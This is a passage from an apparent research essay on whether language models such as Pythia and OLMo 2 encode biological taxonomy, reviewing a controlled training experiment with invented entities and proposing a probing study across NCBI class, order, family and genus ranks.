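When the invented text stopped appearing in training at step 5,000, both the memorised facts and the preference for relatives faded within a few hundred steps. When the researchers instead regrouped the same entities under a second taxonomy, the models forgot the first taxonomy and learned the second less well than models never trained on the first. This may be relevant to reclassified species, although real text about an old genus rarely stops abruptly.

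Models with more ordinary training beforehand generally learned to extend properties along the tree more strongly. Larger models did so more weakly when the amount of invented text stayed the same. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can store each fact separately and has less need to group the entities. If so, larger models should memorise the facts faster but extend properties more slowly. They tested this on the Pythia family and found both patterns.

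This result supports their explanation but does not prove it. Each model kept the learning rate of its original training, so size was not the only difference between them. The researchers published recovered trees only for Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, so weaker generalisation in the larger models does not show that their activations contain a poorer tree. Developers usually train larger models on more data, and the result may change if the data grows with the model.

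#### What follows for coverage

The experiment is the best evidence here that coverage can cause a taxonomic structure to appear, because the researchers controlled the text. It also shows that the text doesn't have to name the family, since descriptions of shared traits were enough. Counts of passages that mention both a species and its family may therefore underestimate how much information about classification the training text contains.

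Each sentence topic appeared in every batch, so the model was trained on every fact at least 5,000 times, more than the threshold of about 1,000 joint mentions found for linear relations in OLMo 7B. When the researchers added the text less often, the models failed to memorise even the facts they were trained on. In a check with much larger batches, the invented text made up only about 0.1 per cent of the total and the results kept the same order, but each fact was repeated just as many times. Most species in the NCBI database appear in training text far less often than these facts did.

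Using only eight entities also avoids most of the difficulties of classifying 10,215 families. There is ample room for each group to have its own direction, whereas the models considered earlier have too few dimensions to put all the NCBI families at exact right angles. Every invented group had equally clear evidence, and no entity resembled a distant group as dolphins resemble fish. Having fewer wrong answers also makes errors less likely. If each wrong answer had a one-in-1,000 chance of outscoring the right one, seven wrong answers would cause an error less than 1 per cent of the time. With 10,214 wrong answers, about ten would outscore the right one on average.

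### An experiment on the NCBI ranks

A study with OLMo 2 could separate the three explanations, because researchers can count how often names appear in its training text. The main comparison would cover class, order and family. Genus needs a separate test because a Latin species name includes the genus.

For each of the three ranks, the researcher would choose 20 taxa that each contain at least eight groups at the next rank down. In each taxon, five or more of these groups would supply 100 training species, and three or more others would supply 45 test species. That makes 2,900 species per rank and at most 8,700 in all. Of the 45 test species, 15 would be drawn at random, 15 would have few joint mentions with the taxon (say 3 to 30) and 15 would have many (say 100 to 1,000). The cut-offs would depend on the counts, because a taxon is usable only if it has enough species in both bands. The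 researcher should also match the taxa by how often their names appear, and leave out species whose family is named after their genus.

The steps would be as follows:

1. Train linear probes with 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 species per taxon, and a small non-linear probe on the same sets. Run both on the name's last token and on the last token of "belongs to the family", or the equivalent for the other ranks.
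2. Train a letter classifier on the same names, and repeat the non-linear probe with random families assigned to whole genera.
3. Ask the model to choose among the same 20 taxa by comparing the probabilities of their names, in three phrasings. Subtract each name's average score over all organisms, so that famous families do not win by default.
4. For organisms the model gets wrong, repeat the question after a descriptive passage that omits the family, and again with the lineage stated.

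The model and the probes would then choose from the same 20 options, with a 5 per cent chance of guessing correctly. Each rank would have 300 test species in each band. The margin of error for a difference between two ranks would be about 8 percentage points if all species were independent, or 11 if resemblance within taxa doubled the variance. The study could therefore reliably detect a fall of 20 points, but not a fall of 5.

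| Explanation | Outcome that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Coverage limit | Class beats family by 20 points or more in the random draw, but by less than 10 after matching for frequency; most errors involve organisms the model cannot place even after the passage |
| Representation limit | For organisms the model places correctly, the linear probe gains less than 2 points between 50 and 100 examples and stays at least 15 points below the model; the non-linear probe closes most of the gap but does poorly on random families |
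| Probe limit | For the same organisms, linear accuracy is still rising by 5 points or more between 50 and 100 examples, or the gap between ranks appears with 5 examples and disappears with 100 |

A mixed result is likely, because different organisms can fail for different reasons. If the linear probe levels off and the non-linear one is no better, the model may compute the family only when asked about it. In that case, the probe at the end of the question should succeed where the probe on the name fails.

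The genus test could use 20 bird and mammal genera, each with at least 30 species that have English names. The probe would be trained on 20 species per genus and tested on ten, then compared with a family probe given the same number of examples. With 200 test species per rank, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy would be at least 10 points. English names often reveal the group, so only accuracy above the letter classifier's should count.

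Even with frequency matching, the evidence for a coverage limit is correlational. To test it directly, the researcher could use the method of Sobotka and colleagues and give 400 obscure species invented names that don't reveal their genus. Continued training would include true descriptions of 200 of them, without their family names, and equally long descriptions of the other 200 with the traits shuffled among families. While the training still included these descriptions, the researcher would refit the family probe on its usual organisms and test it on the invented names.

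If the probe places the accurately described species in the correct family at least 10 percentage points more often than the others, missing text was part of the problem. If the model can name their families but the probe cannot identify them, even with 100 examples per family, text alone did not produce a linear representation. If neither the model nor the probe can identify the families, the descriptions may have been too few or too vague, and the researcher would need to repeat the test with more text before drawing a conclusion.
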